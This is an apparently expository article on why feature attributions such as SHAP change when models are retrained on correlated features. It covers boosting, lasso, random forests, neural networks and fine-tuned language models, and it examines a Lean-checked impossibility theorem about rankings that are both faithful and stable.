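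Caraker and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They took the split counts and proportionality as axioms, so Lean verified that the ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$ follows from these axioms, but not that boosting produces those counts.

The measurements suggest that it usually does not. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models of 100 trees on 2,000 simulated rows, with ten features in two groups of five, and repeated this for 30 seeds. The table gives the ratio of split counts within a group at five levels of correlation:

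| Trees | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |

Caraker and colleagues explain the shortfall well for one-split trees. A single split reduces a continuous feature to two values, so it captures only part of the signal. If the feature is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the split is at the mean, the averages of the two halves are $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ above and below the mean, so the two-valued version keeps $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. Replacing $\rho^2$ with $(2/\pi)\rho^2$ in the ratio gives 2.07 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99.

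For deeper trees, the captured fraction is just fitted to the results, at 0.30 for depth 3 and 0.60 for depth 6. The depth-6 value gives a ratio of 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.90, but only 1.06 at a correlation of 0.3, well below the measured 1.65. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the lower splits of a depth-3 tree use other members of the group and offset the choice at the root, while in very deep trees a feature used at the root tends to reappear further down.

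At a correlation of 0.3, every measured ratio is above the formula's 1.10, so something besides correlation must cause much of the imbalance. Selection may be one cause, because the feature at the first root is often the one that best fits the sample, and it would receive more splits later even if earlier trees didn't influence later ones. The measurements also used a learning rate of 1.0, while the derivation assumes a small one.

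Attribution is also only approximately proportional to the number of splits. In models of the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the standard deviation of attribution per split across features was 35% of the mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction. Even that description overstates its accuracy at depth 3 and a correlation of 0.9, where the formula predicts an advantage of 426% and the measured advantage is 30%.

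### Lasso

Lasso is linear regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, observed that lasso tends to keep only one feature from a highly correlated group, and that little determines which one.

The sample with covariances of 1.92 and 1.88 shows why. If Lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty with weight $\lambda$, a feature enters the model only when its covariance with the residual reaches $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1.6$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 0.32, which leaves $x_2$ with a covariance of 1.592, just below the threshold. If the two covariances were swapped, Lasso would keep $x_2$ and drop $x_1$. At $\lambda = 0.19$, Lasso keeps both features in the original sample, with coefficients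 of 1.10 and 0.70.

Lasso can keep more than one feature from a correlated group, as the example shows. Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that it keeps exactly one, which would make the ratio of attributions infinite at any positive correlation. Zou and Hastie prove that even when two features are identical, Lasso can divide the combined coefficient between them in any proportion without changing the error or the penalty. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, must give identical features equal coefficients.

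Lasso also differs from boosting in where the variation comes from. If there are more rows than features and no feature is an exact combination of others, lasso has a unique solution, so retraining on the same data with the same penalty returns the same model. The explanation can change only if the data or the penalty changes. The penalty may change, for example, if the lender chooses it by cross-validation and divides the rows at random.

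*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves a worst-case result about uniform stability, which limits how much changing one training example can change the model's loss. For ridge regression, this limit is inversely proportional to the number of examples, but for Lasso the proof rules out any useful limit. The result is about losses, so it does not show how often the leading feature changes.

*Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression* (2008) explains that linear boosting with very small steps, known as forward stagewise regression, behaves much like Lasso. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) treats this method as an idealised form of gradient boosting. In a simulation with many correlated features, the stagewise coefficients changed smoothly as fitting continued, while Lasso's fluctuated widely. In the two-feature example, stopping after three steps would give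 a model that uses only $x_1$, like Lasso with a strong penalty. Further training brings in $x_2$.

### Random forests

A tutorial in the XGBoost documentation compares boosting with random forests when two features are perfectly correlated. A random forest trains its trees independently, usually on random samples of rows and features, and averages their outputs. About half the trees use each feature, so the importance is split between them. In boosting, once a tree has learned the link between one feature and the outcome, later trees gain little from using either feature, so all the importance goes to the one used first. The tutorial adds that real cases are not always this simple.

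This mechanism differs from first-mover bias, in which later trees keep splitting on the feature that was chosen first. It is strongest when the learning rate is high. At a rate of 0.1, the first tree removes only a tenth of what it has fitted from the residual, so later trees still have to split on one of the two features to fit the rest.

Caraker and colleagues calculate how forests divide splits among features. If $m$ features are equally likely to be chosen in each of $T$ one-split trees, each feature gets $T/m$ splits on average, with random deviations that grow only as $\sqrt{T}$. With two features and 100 trees, a typical result is 55 splits against 45, a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, it is 5,050 against 4,950, a ratio of 1.02.

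The calculation assumes that each tree is equally likely to choose either feature. But all the trees learn from the same data, and if the sample slightly favours $x_1$, 60% of them might choose it. The ratio then approaches 1.5 as the forest grows. The seed still matters less and less, because every forest trained on that data approaches the same 60:40 split. This argument doesn't apply to boosting, where each tree depends on the earlier ones.

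Caraker and colleagues call their bound informal in one passage and proved in another, and their Lean files include it only as documentation. Results for real forests are hard to prove in general. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that theoretical work usually assumes simplified trees, infinitely many trees and rows, or a special class of problems.

Random forests ranked features more consistently than XGBoost when Caraker and colleagues retrained both on the breast cancer data, where many features are nearly duplicates. The mean rank correlation between runs was 0.922 for forests and 0.376 for XGBoost, with each XGBoost run choosing the best of 30 models with different settings. On California housing data, the figures were 0.998 and 0.969, but the forest's prediction error was 13% higher. Forests were less consistent about the top five features in simulated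 data with a correlation of 0.9 and a new sample for each run. The top-5 overlap was only 0.375, although the complete rankings had a correlation of 0.978.

Spreading credit across correlated features can also make each one look unimportant when the group as a whole matters. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that permutation importance, the increase in error after shuffling one feature's values, falls towards zero as more correlated features share the same signal. For example, suppose a linear model has five normally distributed features of variance 1, each with a covariance of 1 with the target and correlations of 0.9 with the others. Each has an importance of 0.09. An independent feature with the same variance but a covariance of only 0.5 with the target has an importance of 0.5, so it ranks above all five.

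### Neural networks

Training a neural network starts from random weights and adjusts all of them together, so no feature is fitted before the others. The starting weights can still affect which feature the model relies on more. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical and the target is $x_1 + x_2$. In a linear model trained by gradient descent, both coefficients receive the same updates. If they start at 0.02 and 0.01, they end at 1.005 and 0.995, still 0.01 apart.

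If each feature instead has its own hidden unit, its coefficient is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. The update to each weight is proportional to the other weight in the pair, so larger weights grow faster. If the two weights in each pair start equal and the steps are small, the coefficients keep their 2:1 ratio as they grow, and end at 1.33 and 0.67. In this small network, the initial gap therefore grows from 0.01 to 0.67. Swapping the starting weights would swap the final coefficients and the marginal SHAP values, without changing the prediction for any input that can occur.

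Larger networks combine features in shared units, so this calculation gives no general ratio for them. Caraker and colleagues argue that standard ways of setting the initial weights treat all features alike, so any member of a correlated group could become dominant. Their theorem applies if training makes one feature dominant in each group. They assume this rather than prove it, though the order of features often changed when they retrained networks with new initial weights.

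## How much do attributions change when a model is retrained?

Retraining can leave an explanation unchanged or make either of two features equally likely to rank above the other, depending on the data, the model and the measure. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers varied different things. Some changed only the random seed, some also changed the training rows or a setting, and some reran only the explainer on a fixed model.

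### Boosted trees on 77 data sets

The broadest survey is by Caraker and colleagues, who trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark and the scikit-learn library. Each model had 50 trees of depth 4, and each tree used a random 80% of the rows and columns. They calculated each feature's mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of 500 cases, then checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5.

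They called a data set unstable if any such pair had a minority share above 10%. With 20 models, that means at least three ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority, a flip rate of at least 27%. Of the 77 data sets, 71 had a correlated pair and 52 (68%) were unstable. Among data sets with fewer than 20 features, 35% were unstable, compared with 93% of larger ones.

Caraker and colleagues describe the 68% as a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. If a pair's true minority share is 10%, the chance of finding at least three models in the minority is only 32%. At a true share of 15%, it is 60%. (One passage gives 60% for the 10% threshold, but the binomial calculation gives 32%.)

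But these chances apply to a single pair, and one pair is enough for a data set to count as unstable. A pair with a true share of 5% is below the threshold but still has a 7.5% chance of producing three models that disagree with the rest. Among 30 independent pairs like this, at least one would do so 90% of the time. Pairs from the same data set are not independent, but a data set with 100 features has 4,950 of them, so false alarms could easily offset the missed cases. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low. The number of pairs may also explain part of the jump from 35% to 93%.

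The survey's criterion also gives the same weight to two features at the bottom of the ranking as to two at the top. It does not show how often the main reason for a decision would change. In a separate experiment, Caraker and colleagues counted unstable pairs among all pairs of features, whatever their correlation:

| Data set | Features | Unstable pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris (two classes) | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
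| California housing | 8 | 1 of 28 | 4% |
| Adult income | 14 | 10 of 91 | 11% |
| German credit | 20 | 47 of 190 | 25% |
| Wine | 13 | 24 of 78 | 31% |
| Communities and crime | 126 | 2,975 of 7,875 | 38% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 30 | 168 of 435 | 39% |

These shares probably overstate the effect of the seed. Caraker and colleagues note that each seed in their experiments generally came with its own split into training and test data. When they kept the split of the breast cancer data fixed and changed only the seed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%, though the least stable pair was still close to a coin toss. The choice of software mattered much less. With a new split for each seed, XGBoost had 162 unstable pairs, compared with 183 for LightGBM and 160 for CatBoost, two other boosting packages.

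### Is it the model or the explainer?

TreeSHAP does not sample subsets of features, so it adds little or no variation of its own to these results. For neural networks, SHAP software usually has to sample, so a study that reruns both training and SHAP mixes variation from retraining with variation from sampling.

Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately on two small and two large data sets. The small ones were a diabetes data set with 392 rows and the German credit data with 988. The large ones were Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers, and census records of 45,960 people in Virginia. The models were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a standard neural network and FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. Each explainer seed came with a new background sample of 100 rows. Five runs of each kind gave ten pairs of explanations per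 case.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more of the variation in attributions on the small data sets, while the explainer caused more on the large ones. Nearly all the percentages they report are for explainer variation. With a fixed FT-Transformer, the top three features changed in 28% of pairs of runs on German credit, 30% on diabetes, 24% on the census data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Because the model was fixed, these figures don't measure the effect of retraining. The paper plots the retraining results as distributions, which allow a comparison between the two sources but don't provide matching percentages.

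The result for large data sets also depends on how much computation is used to produce the explanations. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background sample for Give Me Some Credit from 100 rows to 1,600, the share of cases in which the top three features changed fell from 49% to 19%. A larger sample would not remove the variation from retraining, so with enough computation, retraining could become the larger source of variation on large data sets too. The four data sets also differ in ways other than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. For XGBoost, the tuning procedure could choose a setting without subsampling, which would leave no retraining variation to measure.

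Caraker and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the breast cancer data, which has 569 rows. Across 20 neural networks, 380 of 435 feature pairs (87%) were unstable. When they kept one network and drew 20 background samples of 50 rows each, 47 pairs were unstable, and with samples of 200 rows, 18 were. Two measurements of tumour size, worst perimeter and worst area, had a minority share of 40% across the networks but never changed order when only the background sample changed. This fits Hwang and colleagues' finding for small data sets, although some of the 87% may again come from different training rows.

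### Why distances can hide a change of ranking

Hwang and colleagues measured the difference between two explanations by their $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions. This distance almost never exceeded a reference level, even though the top three features often changed.

The way they built the reference level explains much of this contrast. They assumed two explanations that each spread a total attribution of 0.4 over the features at random, with most of it going to a third of them. For ten features, their formula puts two such explanations typically at least 0.125 apart. On Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, explanations with random background samples were on average 0.006 to 0.010 from the explanation that used all the training data. Two of them would therefore be no more than about 0.02 apart on average, far below the reference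 level. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in this data set became seriously delinquent, so most predicted probabilities and their attributions are probably small. A reference level based on a total of 0.4 is too coarse for detecting changes among them.

Whether a ranking changes depends on the gaps between neighbouring features' attributions. For one applicant in the German credit data, the top three features differed completely between two SHAP runs. The network gave this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and the median attributions over five runs were 0.055 for savings, 0.050 for checking account status, 0.042 for credit amount and 0.038 for credit history. Credit amount varied from 0.018 to 0.088 and ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This was an extreme case, as no feature was in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while three features were for the median applicant.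 The variation here came from the explainer, but retraining can reorder features in the same way when their attributions are this close.

### Which part of neural network training matters most?

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained four pools of 100 neural networks to separate three sources of retraining variation. Networks in the first pool differed only in their initial weights, those in the second only in the order of the training data, and those in the third only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. The fourth pool varied all three.

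Apicella and colleagues used five data sets: recordings of spoken letters with 617 features, handwritten digits with 64, simulated waveforms with 21, and two image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used networks with two hidden layers for the first three and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, for the image collections.

The researchers used four explanation methods, none of which was SHAP. Two use gradients, a third hides parts of the input and records the change in output, and the fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the output backwards through the network until each input has a share. The researchers compared only networks that predicted the same class for an input. They measured top-k overlap, with $k$ set to 5, 10, 20 or 25% of the features.

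Overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights changed, and similarly low when the initial weights, data order and dropout all changed. It was higher when only the data order or dropout changed. This pattern held for all four explanation methods, but the differences were smaller on the images. Earlier studies had found similar effects. Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed showed in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that initial weights and the order of training samples can change SHAP and integrated-gradients explanations. Müller, Toborek and colleagues examined initialisation and the settings of the explanation methods in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023).

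An overlap between two explanations means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated explanations share, on average, 10% of their top 10% of features, however many features there are. Having more features makes this chance overlap less variable but doesn't raise its average. Accidental agreement therefore can't explain the smaller differences on images, although Apicella and colleagues suggest it is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values, than on tables, where it contains only a few. They also suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting point, but their experiments can't test this because the type of network changed along with the type of data.

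#### Larger Rashomon sets with more agreement

On the tabular data, changing the initial weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets and the least agreement between explanations. Small sets and low agreement can occur together because Apicella and colleagues measured a set's size by counting how many of the 100 trained networks had an accuracy close to the best one. The count therefore depends on how widely the accuracies are spread.

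On the handwritten digits with a batch size of 32, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points when the initial weights varied and 0.3 points when dropout varied. If the accuracies were normally distributed, the best of 100 networks would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Of each 100, about 20 networks with varied initial weights and 80 with varied dropout would then be within one point of the best. The dropout group would be larger, but all its networks started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order.

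On the images, allowing a larger loss of accuracy brought many more networks into the set but hardly changed how much their explanations overlapped. The size of such a set is therefore a poor guide to how much explanations will vary.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from an already trained network, so most of the initial weights are the same for every seed. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 models on each of several text classification data sets, using RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. The seed determined the order of the texts, the dropout and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

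They kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and only texts that all of these models labeled the same way. They then explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling, so all the variation came from training. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models, then averaged the correlations.

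The first task was to distinguish ten-word sentences containing the name "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James". All the models reached 100% accuracy. Their explanations were almost perfectly stable and assigned nearly all the relevance to the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify every sentence correctly by checking for "John", but sentences in the second class no longer contained a word that identified them. Stability for this class fell to about 0.7. Layer-wise relevance propagation can only assign scores to words that are present, so it cannot show that the absence of "John" decided the label.

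A score of 0.7 also overstates how similar the models are, because each model's explanation is compared with an average of the others, and averaging removes much of the variation. If every pair of models has the same correlation $r$, the correlation between one model and the average of many others is about $\sqrt{r}$. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models.

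Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. In one, models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. In the other, they separated news reports from opinion pieces with about 96% accuracy. Stability differed significantly between the tasks, and the researchers suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabulary. However, the news texts were also more than twice as long, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of vocabulary. Of the factors they tested, the task had the largest effect, the class a medium one and word order the smallest.

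Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller language model, on movie reviews with five seeds. They ranked words by the attention they received rather than by SHAP values. The average rank correlation between models was 0.956, but 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had a minority share above 10%, which means that at least one of the five models ordered the two words differently from the majority. Training for three epochs instead of one left the figure at 14.5%. They also report a figure of 88%, but for models they made by adding random noise to the attention weights, so it does not measure the effect of retraining.

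### Changing a setting instead of the seed

Even when training has only one solution, as it usually does for lasso, the explanation can depend on a setting that has little effect on accuracy. Bensmail (2026, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*) studied this with logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test sets in 100 ways and, for each split, fitted models with 100 regularisation strengths.

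Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points on average, but the average explanations at the two ends of the range shared about 34 of their top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised ones.

The change was gradual, occurring as the regularisation strength varied by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. Within either part of the range, the SHAP explanations of two models shared 46 to 48 of their top 50 genes on average, so a small adjustment would barely alter the list. But the default search in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, covers both parts of the range, so a tiny difference in cross-validation accuracy can determine which genes a researcher reports.

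Bensmail also varied only the seed for two other types of model on the same data. Boosted trees, trained with random subsampling, mostly produced similar attributions. Most deep networks also had similar attributions, but in a minority the attributions pointed in the opposite direction.

Some of the reversed explanations could come from networks that use the gene in the same way as the rest, because Bensmail applied SHAP to the network's raw score for one class. If a network has a separate score for each of two classes, its predicted probability depends on the difference between them. A gene can then lower the tumour score and still raise the predicted probability of a tumour, provided it lowers the other score even more.

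Changing the patients had a much larger effect. Bensmail reconstructed a published biomarker workflow, refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients and averaged the explanations. The single model closest to the average shared only 23 of its top 50 genes, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 models. The disagreement remained when Bensmail explained the models on the same patients. These models are not siblings, because their training data differed, so the result should not be attributed to the seed.

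### Correlated features that stay in order

Correlation alone does not make an explanation unstable. Caraker and colleagues tested this on 32,581 loans from LendingClub. Borrower age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and two other pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.5. None of the three pairs was unstable. Age contributed about three times as much as credit history, so the variation between models was too small to reverse their order.

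They found the same in simulated credit data with 25 XGBoost models. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, but every model ranked them in the same order because one was clearly more important. Income and the debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99, and their minority share was 8%.

In the breast cancer data, the pairs with the highest correlations were not the least stable:

| Pair of features | Correlation | Flip rate |
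| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Each seed again came with different training and test rows, so the rates include some variation from the data. This should matter less when comparing the pairs.

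### What predicts the size of the change?

The order of two features depends on the average gap between their importances and on how much that gap varies from model to model. Caraker and colleagues write $\Delta$ for the average gap and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. If the gap is normally distributed across models, the expected share of models that reverse the usual order is

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma),$$

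where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if income leads the debt ratio by 0.02 on average and the standard deviation is 0.04, the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 31% of models should put the debt ratio first. If the standard deviation were 0.01, only about 2% would.

Caraker and colleagues compared this formula with 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six data sets:

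| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Pairs | Predicted share | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Above 3 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The formula works well except when the gap is small compared with its variation, possibly because some features are hardly ever used. If two features have attributions of zero in nearly every model, their gap is close to zero, but their order seldom changes.

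The ratio and the observed share agree partly because they come from the same attributions. Caraker and colleagues checked this for a closely related statistic on the breast cancer data. Its correlation with the flip rate was −0.89, but even randomly generated attributions gave −0.56. The formula also requires several trained models, because how much the gap varies can't be measured from just one.

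#### Correlation

Correlation mainly affects $\sigma$, because it lets models shift weight between two features with little loss of accuracy. Caraker and colleagues tried 27 combinations of learning rate, tree depth and number of trees on simulated data. The flip rate never fell below 38.7% at a correlation of 0.5 or below 47.2% at a correlation of 0.9. If the features are similar enough in importance, even a moderate correlation can make their order unreliable, and tuning does little to help.

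#### Sample size

More data should reduce $\sigma$ when the variation comes from random subsets of rows. If $\sigma$ falls with the square root of the number of rows, a pair of features with $\Delta/\sigma = 0.5$ would have a ratio of 1 with four times as much data and 2 with sixteen times as much. The expected share of reversals would fall from 31% to 16% and then to 2%. But if the two features are equally important, $\Delta$ is zero and more data will not make their order consistent.

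Poiret, Grigis and colleagues found in *Can We Agree?* (2023) that explanations within a Rashomon set became more consistent as training data grew. This is more direct evidence for the effect of data size than the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, which shows only that retraining tends to matter more than the explainer on small data sets.

The number of rows can overstate how much information the data contain. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when the two classes were equally common, and all 20 were when one class was five times as common. In another simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. The researchers suggest that rare classes and missing values allow more models to fit the data equally well.

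#### Agreement between predictions

Brunet and colleagues found that models can make the same prediction but have different gradients. The distance to the decision boundary can also vary independently of the prediction and the gradients.

A confident prediction does not always have a more stable explanation either. When Hwang and colleagues varied only the explainer, explanations were generally more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, but the reverse was true for several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

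#### The choice of measure

How stable a set of explanations looks depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues tested FT-Transformer on the German credit data, keeping the model fixed and averaging over four ways of choosing the background data. The top two features changed in 14.3% of pairs of runs, the top three in 25.9%, the top four in 35.8% and the top five in 45.7%. A study that reported only the top five would therefore show about three times as much instability as one that reported only the top two.

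Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models to classify newsgroup posts by the words in them. The average rank correlation between models was 0.905, and only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold. But the most important word was unstable for 60% of individual posts, and the top three words were unstable for 91%. A global ranking can therefore stay much the same while the explanations of individual predictions change.

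Instability also depends on the importance method. On the breast cancer data, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher variance of permutation scores. Permutation importance shuffles values at random, so some of that variance may come from the method itself rather than from retraining. Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance.

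## Can one ranking be faithful to each model and stable across models?

If retraining can reverse the order of two features, a lender might look for a single ranking that holds for all the models trained on the same data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that if two of the models order some pair of features differently, no ranking can both order every pair and hold for all the models. The proof takes four lines, so the more interesting questions are when models disagree and how often.

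### The theorem

Write $I_j(f)$ for the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and $j \succ k$ for "feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$". Caraker and colleagues define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for any two features, either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$.

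Their premise, which they call the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in the same correlated group there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$I_j(f) > I_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad I_k(f') > I_j(f').$$

Suppose a ranking has all three properties, and let $j$ be income and $k$ the debt ratio. Completeness requires the ranking to put one above the other, say $j \succ k$. Stability requires the same order for every model, including $f'$. But the debt ratio is more important in $f'$, so faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, a contradiction. If the ranking instead has $k \succ j$, the same argument contradicts faithfulness to $f$.

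With faithfulness defined this way, the proof doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j \succ k$, faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, and no ranking can contain both. A tie would be unfaithful to both models. Under a weaker definition, a ranking is faithful if it never puts $k$ above $j$ when $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$. A tie then contradicts neither model, so the proof needs completeness to rule out ties. The weaker definition applies from here on.

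Some explanations have no equivalent of a tie. Caraker and colleagues consider yes-or-no explanations, such as whether a SHAP value is positive, in the repository for their proofs. If the answer differs between two models, faithfulness and stability already conflict, and there is no third property to give up.

### Why good models disagree

Caraker and colleagues derive the premise from symmetry. Suppose that swapping income and the debt ratio leaves the joint distribution of features and outcome unchanged. Take any model in which income is more important and swap its two inputs. The new model has the same expected error, but now the debt ratio is more important. The earlier models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are such a pair.

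This shows that the reversed model exists, but not that training would ever return it. A further theorem therefore adds a condition on the learning algorithm: if someone swaps two columns of the training data, the algorithm must return the swapped model with the same probability as it returned the original. Since the swapped data set was just as likely to occur as the original,

$$P(I_j > I_k) = P(I_k > I_j).$$

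If exact ties never occur, both probabilities are one half. Two independently trained models disagree if one puts $j$ first and the other puts $k$ first, which can happen in two ways, so the flip rate is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

Caraker and colleagues call their argument against exact ties informal, and a tree model that uses neither feature would be a counterexample. The premise still holds as long as ties do not always occur, but ties would lower the flip rate.

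#### New seeds or new data?

The figure of one half is an average over both new data sets and new seeds. A lender who retrains on the same data changes only the seed, and that data set may by chance favour one feature, as in the earlier sample with covariances of 1.92 and 1.88.

For a given data set, let $p$ be the share of seeds that put $j$ first. Symmetry implies only that $p$ averages one half over all data sets. The flip rate among siblings is $2p(1-p)$, and its average is

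$$\tfrac12 - 2\operatorname{Var}(p).$$

If half of all data sets give $p = 0.9$ and the other half give $p = 0.1$, siblings disagree 18% of the time, while models trained on different data sets disagree half the time. With a deterministic algorithm, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so siblings never disagree.

Both randomness in training and differences in the training data can make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the same data with random subsampling and found 67 unstable pairs of features. When they instead fixed the seed and gave each model a different 80% of the rows, they found 45. In both cases, each feature in the least stable pair ranked above the other in close to half of the models.

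#### Larger groups

For boosting, Caraker and colleagues also calculate the flip rate in a group of $m$ interchangeable features. They assume that each feature is equally likely to be chosen first and that the others then receive equal numbers of splits. Feature $j$ therefore ranks above $k$ in $1/m$ of the models, below it in another $1/m$, and level with it in the rest. The chance that two models rank them in opposite orders is $2/m^2$, or 8% in a group of five.

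A complete ranking has to break the ties. If it does so at random, the probability that $j$ ranks above $k$ becomes

$$\frac1m + \frac12 \cdot \frac{m-2}{m} = \frac12,$$

and the flip rate returns to one half for a group of any size.

### What did Lean check?

The paper lists 305 theorems and lemmas that Lean verified from 16 axioms. The main theorem uses none of these axioms, because the disagreement between two models is a hypothesis of the theorem. Other results depend on more assumptions:

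| Result | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | Two models rank a pair in opposite orders |
| The same result for gradient boosting | The idealised split counts, and that each feature in a group comes first in some model |
| The attribution ratio $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | The split counts, and that attributions are proportional to splits within each model |
| Equal average attributions within a group | Also that the constant of proportionality is the same in all models, and that each feature comes first equally often |

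The repository instead has 357 theorems and only 6 axioms. Caraker and colleagues removed the other ten axioms partly by turning assumptions into definitions. For example, the split count now follows the formula by definition. This makes the logic tidier but provides no new evidence about real boosted trees.

Caraker and colleagues showed that the domain-specific axioms are consistent with one another by constructing a small artificial example that satisfies all of them. Formalising the proofs exposed two contradictions in an earlier version. One axiom had stated that each feature comes first equally often in any collection of models. A collection that repeats a single model violates this, so the axiom could have been used to prove anything.

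### Does the premise do all the work?

The theorem follows almost directly from the premise that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, since one fixed order can't match both. For boosting and neural networks, Caraker and colleagues derive this premise by assuming that training makes one feature dominant in each correlated group and that every feature in the group is dominant in some model. This comes close to assuming the premise itself.

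They defend the short proof by comparing it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no voting rule can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. They see their contribution as finding the right premise and working out what remains possible. But they concede in an appendix that the comparison is loose. Arrow allowed the collective ranking to depend on every voter and still reached a contradiction, while a stable ranking can't depend on the model at all, which they acknowledge makes the conflict trivial.

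The theorem also leaves open whether SHAP describes a single model well. In an earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how even a single model behaves.

### Features that are only roughly interchangeable

Two real features are rarely exactly symmetric, but the premise does not require exact symmetry. Suppose the target is $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ plus noise, where both coefficients are positive and the features have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The cheapest way to reach the point where the order reverses is to move both coefficients to their average, which adds $(1-\rho)(\beta_1 - \beta_2)^2/2$ to the mean squared error. A Rashomon set with tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore contains linear models with both orders whenever

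$$|\beta_1 - \beta_2| < \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\rho}}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, the coefficients can differ by up to 0.14 if the features are independent, 0.45 if their correlation is 0.9, and 1.41 if it is 0.99.

The symmetry argument doesn't depend on correlation, although Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as a way to escape the theorem. Two independent features with equal effects are also interchangeable, so either order would be equally likely across new data sets. The formula also shows that correlation extends the problem to features whose effects differ.

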